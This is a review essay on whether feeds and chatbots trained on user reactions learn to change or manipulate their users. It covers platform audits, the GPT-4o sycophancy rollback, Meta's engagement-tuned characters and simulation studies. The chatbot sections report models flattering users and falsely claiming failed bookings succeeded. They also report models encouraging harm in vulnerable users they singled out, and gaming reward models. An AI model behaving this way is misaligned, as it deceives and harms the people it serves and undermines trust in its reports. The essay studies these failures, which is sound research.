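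Most studies of YouTube measure only what users are shown, because they use automated accounts, which have no opinions to change. Liu and colleagues review several of these studies. One used 100,000 such accounts and found only slight increases in extremity as the accounts followed recommendations. Another gave its accounts real people's viewing histories and found that an extremist history soon stopped affecting recommendations if the account switched to moderate videos. The studies disagree about which way YouTube leans. One in the review found a centre-right tilt for all users, while *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* found a left tilt using 360 bots in six groups, from far left to far right.

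The newest audits use AI agents to browse. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), each account visits both of X's feeds, which makes the comparison fairer but lets activity on one feed affect the other.

Findings about what people see can also become outdated quickly. Guess and colleagues found that people saw more content from untrustworthy sources when Facebook's algorithm was off. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) cites Bagchi and colleagues' criticism that this difference may have come from a temporary measure Facebook had introduced.

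### Small effects on attitudes

Attitudes change much less than exposure does. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, and seven of the estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. None of their 272 comparisons within particular groups, such as strong partisans or people with little political knowledge, was significant. Politics may be too small a part of Facebook for the change to matter, since it makes up 6.9% of what the median user sees.

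Liu and colleagues found that slanted recommendations made one group of conservatives and one group of moderates slightly more conservative, and had little or no effect on the others' views. The experiment could detect persuasion even in a 23-minute visit, because the opening video, which the researchers assigned at random, shifted moderates' views.

The experiments that targeted hostile content had more effect. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of it from some people's feeds, and after a week those people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. People who saw more of it felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, ranging from nearly zero to more than 4 degrees, but chance is a less likely explanation because the effects were similar in size and opposite in direction. People also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but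 those emotions had faded by the final survey.

Stray and colleagues followed people for longer and found a similar effect. Their rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over four decades, so a change of this size would undo about two and a half years of growth. Two of the rankings had significant effects on their own. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added posts from credible news sources with a range of political views.

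These rankings made people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. People spent less time each day on Facebook and Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. If X's algorithm had already been holding people's attention as well as possible, an outside team with a browser extension should not have been able to increase the time they spent there. An algorithm that misses such a simple gain seems unlikely to have learned to change people's politics for later profit, which is much harder. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and X may not be trying to maximise time.

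### The strongest case for an effect

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to supporting Russell, because it tested the platform's own algorithm and found that the algorithm changed opinions. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those the researchers switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities than those who stayed on it. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

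Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who left it for the chronological feed ended up only 0.02 standard deviations more conservative on the overall measure of political attitudes than those who stayed on it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people follow new accounts while the algorithm is on and keep following them when it goes off, so they keep seeing the posts. Among people who had shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account from the researchers' list after seven weeks, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Lasting follows could also explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no effect, since it only switched the algorithm off.

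The asymmetry may also have arisen because different kinds of people started on each feed. Only 24% of participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over X's default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but people who choose the chronological feed may still react differently to political posts.

The pattern doesn't fit Russell's mechanism well. If the algorithm gained by making people extreme, it should push left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, as the simulated recommender did. Instead, opinions moved in one direction. Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the change, although the sample was too small to be sure. Affective polarisation and party loyalty stayed the same. A simpler explanation is that the algorithm showed people more conservative posts, which persuaded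 some users.

### Habits and preferences

Feeds clearly affect how much people use a platform. Guess and colleagues report that people on date-ordered feeds spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. On X, switching on the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. But people may leave a feed sooner because it is dull, even if their habits haven't changed. To show a change of habit, researchers would have to put both groups back on the same feed and see whether the difference lasted.

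Gauthier and colleagues did something like this by comparing what people's chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the study. For people who had used the algorithm for the seven weeks, those feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. The difference came from whom they now followed, which is a lasting change in what they had arranged to see.

It is less clear whether this is also a change in preference. The algorithm may have given someone a taste for conservative activists, which is what Russell describes, or it may have introduced her to an activist she would have followed years earlier if she had known about him. The list of accounts she follows would look the same in either case.

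The changes in people's choices in the video experiment can be explained by the options they were offered, without any change in what they wanted. With slanted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos more often by 6 percentage points, and conservatives chose conservative ones more often by 12. But the slanted recommendations contained more of those videos, so someone picking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points.

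Some evidence suggests that people's existing preferences persist when their feed changes. When Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, people became more likely to react to, comment on or share each one they still saw. They also became less likely to engage with any given post from the other side.

### Weeks and years

None of this evidence shows what ten years of using a feed would do. Suppose a feed raises polarisation by 0.01 standard deviations every three months. The three-month experiment by Nyhan and colleagues could detect effects on affective polarisation only down to about 0.019 standard deviations, so it would probably have missed this one. If none of the effect fades, the total after ten years is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 standard deviations, far larger than anything in the table. If half of the accumulated effect fades every three months, the total levels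 off at only 0.02. A short experiment can't distinguish these cases unless it also measures how quickly the effect fades.

The people in these experiments had also used the platforms for years. If a feed has most of its effect early on, as the X results suggest, changing it later tells us little about the original effect. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this and call for longer experiments or experiments on new users. They found no difference between people who had joined Facebook recently and those who had joined long ago, which is slight evidence against an effect that builds up over time, although early and late joiners differ in other ways.

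An experiment on individuals also changes the algorithm only for its participants. Their friends, and the politicians and journalists they read, still respond to the old one. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the algorithm for all users would have a larger effect, because people who see less hostile content share less of it and because people who write posts would adapt to the new algorithm. For the same reason, the published experiments could miss damage to public debate, as companies' A/B tests do.

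Stray and colleagues argue that six months was long enough for their purpose, since people usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That may be true of how people use an app, but political identity probably changes more slowly. The University of St.Gallen's statement about the X study, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, suggests that opinions on current issues shift quickly, while deeper loyalties may take much longer than several weeks to change.

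Long-run effects are possible, then, but an experiment's failure to exclude them is not evidence that they exist.

### What would show that an algorithm had learned to do it

Even a large effect on attitudes would not establish the last step of Russell's argument. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, the researchers moved the posts themselves, so the effect is evidence of how hostile posts affect people, not of what an algorithm has learned. On X, posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A myopic ranker that favored popular posts would produce much the same feed, and political change could follow as a side effect. The company's own choices are another possible cause, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences.

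Readers on the effective altruism forum identified the missing test while discussing *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, a post recommending a video on the subject. One reader asked about training rather than what an algorithm "intends". Would training still produce a recommender that showed so much extreme content if that content did not make people's views more predictable? The reader guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. If that guess is right, Russell's mechanism does not explain why the feed shows so much extreme content, even if every other step of his argument is true.

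A platform could find out as follows:

1. Train three copies of its recommender on the same records. One counts later rewards. Another counts only the immediate response. The last counts later rewards but scores each item as if it had left the user's preferences unchanged, as in the path-specific objective that Farquhar and colleagues proposed.
2. Assign new users to the copies at random and keep them there for a year or more.
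3. Every few months, show everyone the same random selection of items from unfamiliar sources, and survey their opinions. Differences in what they click on then reflect their preferences, not their menus or the accounts they have discovered.
4. Look for items that the far-sighted copy shows although they cost it clicks at the time, and check whether those items change what people later choose.

If the far-sighted copy changes people more than the copy that gains nothing from changing them, the incentive to change them is the likely cause. If the short-sighted copy changes people just as much as the far-sighted one, a side effect is enough to explain what happens on real platforms. Comparing only the far-sighted and short-sighted copies would not be enough, because a recommender that plans ahead may give up a click for harmless reasons, such as introducing someone to a new subject or finding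 out what she likes.

The copy that does not account for its own influence is the weak point, because it depends on a learned model of users, and the model in the 2022 experiments made large errors.

A simple comparison would need about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in a survey answer, and about 157,000 to detect a difference of 0.01. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce both figures, but most academic teams would still be unable to detect the smaller difference. Pinterest had 12 million people in each group of its test, so it could reach 157,000 if about 1.3% of them answered a survey.

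Only the companies could run it in this form, because they hold the records of what people saw and did, the reward formulas, and the posts the system considered and rejected, and only they can retrain the models. Piccardi and colleagues could not search X's stock of posts, so they added hostile posts collected from other participants' feeds. Gauthier and colleagues had to take most participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and X could have changed its algorithm during the study without telling them.

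The 2020 collaboration shows that a company can let outside researchers study its platform. The lead academics controlled the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The experiments changed what Facebook's ranking system showed people, but they didn't compare systems trained for different goals.

It would also be unethical for a platform to try to radicalise people just to see whether it can. Partly for this reason, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and planned to stop early if they saw signs of harm. Researchers could instead run the test on music or cooking videos, where a change of taste does little damage. If recommenders learn to make people easier to please, the effect should appear there too.

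An easier first step would be for a company to add a measure of each user's preferences to the data used in Facebook's check for RL problems. The check looks for facts about users that the system's actions change and that predict reward, so it would show whether the incentive exists on that platform, though not whether any recommender acts on it. The RecoMind test already had two of the harder parts needed to find that out, 40 million users and a short-sighted recommender to compare with the one that planned ahead. But it ran the comparison within single sessions and measured what people watched, not what they had come to want.

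## Did the same failures appear in chatbots?

Outside researchers can download a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and retrain it on any reward they choose. Only a platform like Facebook can run such experiments on its own feed. OpenAI and Meta have also trained chatbots partly on users' reactions, and both have described what went wrong.

### From clicks to ratings

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Training from human feedback comes next. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate reward model learns to give answers scores that predict these picks:

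P(person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores for answers A and B. If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. RL then adjusts the chatbot to write higher-scoring answers. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices.

A rating resembles a click because it records a person's reaction at one moment, when they may not know what the answer will lead to. If a chatbot falsely tells a man that it has booked his flight, he may well give it a thumbs-up and find out at the airport that he has no booking. But a rating is also a deliberate judgment, which makes it closer to YouTube's star survey than to watch time.

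*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model generally knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users rate their own conversations, the model can exploit what they have told it about themselves. A chatbot also has more ways to please people than a feed does, because it writes its own material.

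The three claims about feeds can also be made about chatbots: that ratings are a poor measure, that a chatbot could earn better ratings by changing its users, and that it has learned to do so. The most studied failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Sycophancy alone supports only the first claim, since a chatbot can earn higher ratings by appealing to users' vanity without changing them.

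### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first explained that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of users, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together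 they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, a user might ask ChatGPT to assess his weak business plan, and the model could either answer frankly or flatter him.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Reward with no weight on thumbs | Reward with 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

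A flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, even though the user and the main signal haven't changed. The weights in X's feed work the same way. OpenAI's accounts don't include its real weights.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was weak evidence. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other measures, so the company was checking the update partly against the reactions it had just trained the model to get. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users had responded well.

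By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is strong evidence that ratings are a poor measure, because OpenAI withdrew a model that had done well on the company's own measures of what users like. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not described a test that removed only the thumbs signal. The episode also doesn't show that the model got higher ratings by changing users, since people can give flattery a thumbs-up without being changed by it.

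OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but Carroll and colleagues' examples show that a longer horizon can also create an incentive to change people's preferences. A chatbot rewarded for how satisfied users are in six months could earn more reward by changing what satisfies them.

### Are ratings to blame?

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preference training: people like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their choices learns to say so. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. They used three tests:

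- **Pushback:** the model answers a mathematical or medical question correctly, and a simulated user then insists that it is wrong. The score is how often the model abandons its answer.
- **Opinion:** a user describes their beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often it sides with the user.
- **Advice:** a user asks for help with a personal problem. The score reflects how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

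Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

| Test | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The large rise in flattering advice came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers selected by developers. One of the biggest later increases came during OLMo 3's final training stage, which rewards answers a program can check rather than answers people approve of. The model sided with the user 82% of the time before that stage and 94% after it.

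The pre-training figures are the least reliable, because a model at that stage continues text and doesn't really hold a conversation, and the team had to discard incoherent replies. But the evidence against blaming preference training comes mainly from comparing the later stages.

Developers can also cause sycophancy by giving a chatbot a friendlier personality. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user also stated a false belief.

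These results weaken the comparison with feeds. A chatbot can learn to flatter people by imitating flattering examples, even if nobody has optimised it for people's reactions. However, the results don't rule out ratings as a cause in OpenAI's case. The open models learned from fixed, published datasets, whereas OpenAI added reactions from its own users. Yang and colleagues did not test the effect of adding those reactions.

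### Do people want to be flattered?

If users reward flattery, companies have a commercial reason to supply it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which *Science* published in 2026, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. Lee (2026) gives the main figures in a Korean article, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"). People approved of what the user had done 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. In about 2,000 cases where most Reddit commenters had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51% of the time.

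The team also ran experiments in which 2,405 people talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot about a conflict. The sycophantic chatbot made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people trusted it more, thought its answers were better and said they were more likely to use it again. It also mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason people were less willing to repair the relationship.

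Approval was therefore a poor measure of good advice here. The experiments are also partial evidence of an incentive to change users, since the chatbot changed people and they wanted to come back. But they may have wanted to come back because they enjoyed the flattery, whether or not it had changed them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test whether the people whose minds changed most were also the most likely to return, and whether the change caused them to return.

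In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached more reassuring conclusions. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and what to predict about the stock market. People first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some talked to a chatbot told to be more sycophantic, and the rest didn't talk to a chatbot.

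The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push these people apart. The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought people only 0.03 standard deviations closer, which chance could explain. So sycophancy did push people apart, but the ordinary chatbot's useful information outweighed that effect.

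People also found the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford result, because Cheng's team compared a flattering chatbot with an unflattering one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering one with one that flattered even more. People may like some flattery but find more of it tiresome. They may also want flattery more after a quarrel with a friend than when choosing investments. Conlon and Schwardmann add that the Stanford comparison had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

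They also sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024, which they take as evidence that the market isn't pushing companies towards more of it. But the trend would also be flat if the market had already pushed companies to the level that users like best.

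Other evidence on the trend is less encouraging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews early research that found larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. In the Russian press, Губайловский reports on a more recent Stanford study in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, writing that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models disappeared within 16 months on average, but that sycophancy grew. The results could depend heavily on the choice of test. Conlon and Schwardmann compare models by counting the arguments in a single reply, so they would miss sycophancy in a model that gives a balanced answer and then abandons it when the user objects.

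### A chatbot tuned for engagement

Meta has gone further than adding a thumbs signal by training the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). It tracked breadth, which is roughly how regularly people used the characters during a week, and depth, which is how much they used them if they used them at all.

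Nobody can compute next week's engagement from a single reply, so Meta needed a proxy to train on. Annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Other models predicted users' own reactions, such as whether they would answer within ten minutes. After each round of training, Meta usually gave the new version to 10% of users for a week and compared them with 10% who had the old one. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

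The exception, version 12, is a clear case of Goodhart's law. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure so far, but depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. On Meta's internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. The chatbot had learned to raise its reward model scores in ways that didn't please people, and it had started using far more emojis. Meta now treats a figure above 65% as a warning.

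The company also found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore learns to score pleasantries highly. Nie and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy. They used predicted reactions only to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate, not as a direct reward in RL.

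Version 12 shows that the reward model was a poor measure of engagement. The A/B tests don't show whether engagement is a poor measure of what people want, because Meta judged the tests mainly by engagement.

The training was fairly myopic, because RL rewarded each reply separately. The weekly tests measured effects over a longer period. A version that made people more attached to their characters by Wednesday would have scored better by Sunday, and Meta would have been more likely to keep it. This is the kind of outer loop that revealed an incentive in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. But Meta's results don't show whether any version changed its users in this way, so they are stronger evidence of an opportunity to change users than of an incentive to do so.

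### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested whether a chatbot trained on users' ratings would learn to manipulate those users. The team included Micah Carroll, who also worked on the 2022 penalty for preference shifts and on dynamic-reward decision processes. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

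| Task | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting something harmful that the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking | Not admitting that a booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

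The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had rarely shown it in most of the tasks. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not all therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, so the team reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and the rest appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using the background information at the start of each conversation, which described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. In a further test, it could still tell them apart when the background information didn't describe anyone as gullible.

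Simple arithmetic shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose 98 of 100 users rate good advice +1 and harmful encouragement −1, and the other two do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns 98 − 2 = 96 points, and encouraging everyone earns −96. Giving the 98 good advice and encouraging the other two earns 100. The majority's ratings train the chatbot to behave well with the majority, but they don't protect users it can tell apart from the majority.

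The team tried two kinds of safeguard. One mixed ordinary safety training data into every round. This improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up 75% of the total. The other used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some tasks, but in therapy and politics the chatbot could still learn to be harmful from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage the trip by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

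Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no worse on them than the original. When the team let the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, though such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The therapy and politics tasks are evidence that ratings can be a poor measure, since the chatbot gives people what they already want. The other two tasks come closer to user tampering. In the advice task, an undecided user tries something harmful because of what the chatbot said, has a good time, and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The higher rating depends on a change in the user, as the reward does in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram. In the booking task, the chatbot avoids a bad rating by making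 the user want the trip less.

These two tasks therefore support all three claims, but only in a simulation where the researchers built in the incentive. Williams and colleagues call the advice task unrealistic. They also didn't train a comparison chatbot that gained nothing from changing the user, so we can't tell how much of the original chatbot's behaviour depended on that gain. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, where planning should matter more, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

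This early result came from models far weaker than those now in use. OpenAI and Meta have since confirmed one part of it, as both found that thumbs-up from real users can reward flattery. It is still unclear whether current chatbots single out vulnerable people. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 models, but their test couldn't detect this, because a chatbot that behaves badly with only 2% of people looks normal unless a test imitates those people.

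### Competing for an audience

In those experiments, each user judged a single chatbot. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had models compete for an audience's approval. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between two versions of each message, and the models trained on the versions that the majority preferred. One variant also trained the models to predict the audience's comments, and models trained this way generally won more often. El and Zou instructed the models to stick to the facts.

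The table shows how often that variant beat the original model and how often a language-model judge found false or misleading claims in the variant's messages.

| Task and model | Contests won | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
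| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking result, shown in the fifth row, is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The increase is real, but it starts from a low base, and more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. The paper's other headline comparisons combine figures from differently trained models. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the model with the 6.3% gain produced only 5.7% more deceptive marketing.

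Some of the false claims were small. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and one post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of 78. Populist language also became more common in campaign statements, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred them at nearly the same rate, 55.9%. El and Zou didn't repeat the check for elections or social media.

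The experiment supports the claim that approval is a poor measure, because training on it usually produced more false claims. But approval and false claims didn't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest with almost no gain in approval, while Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. The study doesn't test the other two claims, because the simulated people's personalities stayed fixed, so no model could benefit later from changing its audience.

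### Models that follow their audiences

An audience can also change because different people join it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. In that experiment, Grok attracted relatively more Republicans and Claude relatively more Democrats, and 71% of people went back to a model they had already favoured. If each company trains its model on its own users' feedback, the models could drift apart and attract even more one-sided audiences.

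To test whether feedback could do this, the team made two copies of a model and trained them on simulated ratings based on opinion surveys. Nine-tenths of the raters were Democrats for one copy and Republicans for the other. The copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties strongly disagree. The two Qwen copies gave different answers to 41% of the questions, the GPT-OSS copies to 21% and the Mistral copies to 12%. In all 15 runs, five for each model, the copy with mostly Democratic raters gave the more Democratic answers on average.

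Törnberg and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of what is happening to real chatbots. The split between audiences was far more extreme than in the earlier experiment, where the parties' choices differed by 10 to 20 percentage points. With gentler training, Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3 to 4% of questions. The team also didn't train pairs of copies on the same audience for comparison, so some of the disagreement may be random.

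They then simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models, each of which moved towards the average opinion of its current users. Small initial differences between the models grew if people cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. Otherwise the models stayed close together. The available data are consistent with either outcome. Nobody has yet tested whether people would notice differences like those between the trained copies and switch models as a result.

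This is auto-induced distributional shift, which Krueger and colleagues illustrated with an inflammatory news outlet, where the mix of users changes even if nobody's opinions do. The study supports the claim about measurement, since it shows that, as with feeds, ratings from a product's existing users are a poor guide to what everyone else wants. It doesn't support the claim that an incentive exists, or that a model has learned to act on one, because none of the simulated models gains by attracting partisans.

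A company can reduce the drift by training on feedback from a wider population. In a smaller test with one version of Qwen, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, on 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the general population, and on 3.8% when all of it did. Personalisation might also keep the models from drifting apart, but when the team trained a single copy of Mistral on balanced feedback that labelled each rater's party, the model learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions.

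## Which ideas did alignment research take over, and which did it pass by?

Chatbots and feeds both learn from people's reactions, so researchers in the two fields could easily have reached the same ideas separately. A resemblance is therefore weak evidence of influence. The evidence is stronger if the same people worked on both, if the later work cites the earlier work where it uses the idea, or if its authors say where they got it. Shared authors are the weakest of these signs, because people who change subject can leave their old ideas behind. If none of these signs is present, it is safer to describe the ideas as developed separately.

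### Where training from human feedback came from

Training from human feedback grew out of experiments on games and simulated robots rather than recommender systems, although a reward model predicts people's approval much as a ranking model predicts their clicks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips of a program's behavior, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it to train the program by reinforcement learning, as developers later did with chatbots. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be hard to reward with a hand-written formula.

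The paper credits earlier research on RL from ratings and rankings, and a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the danger of misspecified goals, but its review of related work mentions no recommender systems. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) continued this work on nine games and reported some reward hacking. Researchers in this line of work therefore encountered the weakness of learned proxies without drawing on recommender systems.

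Research on human feedback did have some influence on research on recommender systems. Jan Leike and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later worked with Krueger on hidden incentives. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* proposes adapting the 2017 method for recommenders.

### The five sub-problems

Vendrov and Nixon expected work on feeds to help with five problems in aligning AGI. The main methods now used for four of those problems seem to have come from elsewhere.

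One idea that alignment research took up was learning from a limited supply of careful judgments. The 2019 proposal cited existing plans by Christiano and others, and Christiano's team had already trained a program with human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. The team trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, though this made the results worse on some tasks. More recently, as *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) explains, developers have avoided costly human labels in mathematics and coding by rewarding answers that software can check.

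Platforms dealt with the same shortage by predicting survey answers, with modest success. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so its predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Models that predict survey answers do much the same job as reward models, but the 2017 paper doesn't mention them, so the two fields seem to have developed the idea independently.

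Developers now state values in language, as Vendrov and Nixon had hoped. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the choices of paid raters. Constitutional AI extends training from human feedback, so it also grew out of work on games and robots.

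Communication with users mostly arrived with chatbots, which can ask and answer questions because they learned from human text. One smaller project, Democratic Fine-Tuning, does have a link to feeds. OpenAI funded the project, which asks people about their values in a chat and uses the answers to train language models. Ecosyste.ms's copy of OpenAI's project list includes Vendrov among the three team members. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* begins by asking readers to imagine being Instagram's recommender.

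Vendrov and Nixon listed other researchers' proposals for making systems robust to attack, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some users of platforms file reports strategically to bury other people's posts, so platforms limit how much such signals count and give users trust scores. Williams and colleagues warn that users could likewise rate a chatbot's harmful answers highly on purpose, but the safeguards they tested don't include trust scores. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Aviv Ovadya* page, Ovadya, who studies feeds, was also on GPT-4's red team, but this isn't evidence that the two fields share a method.

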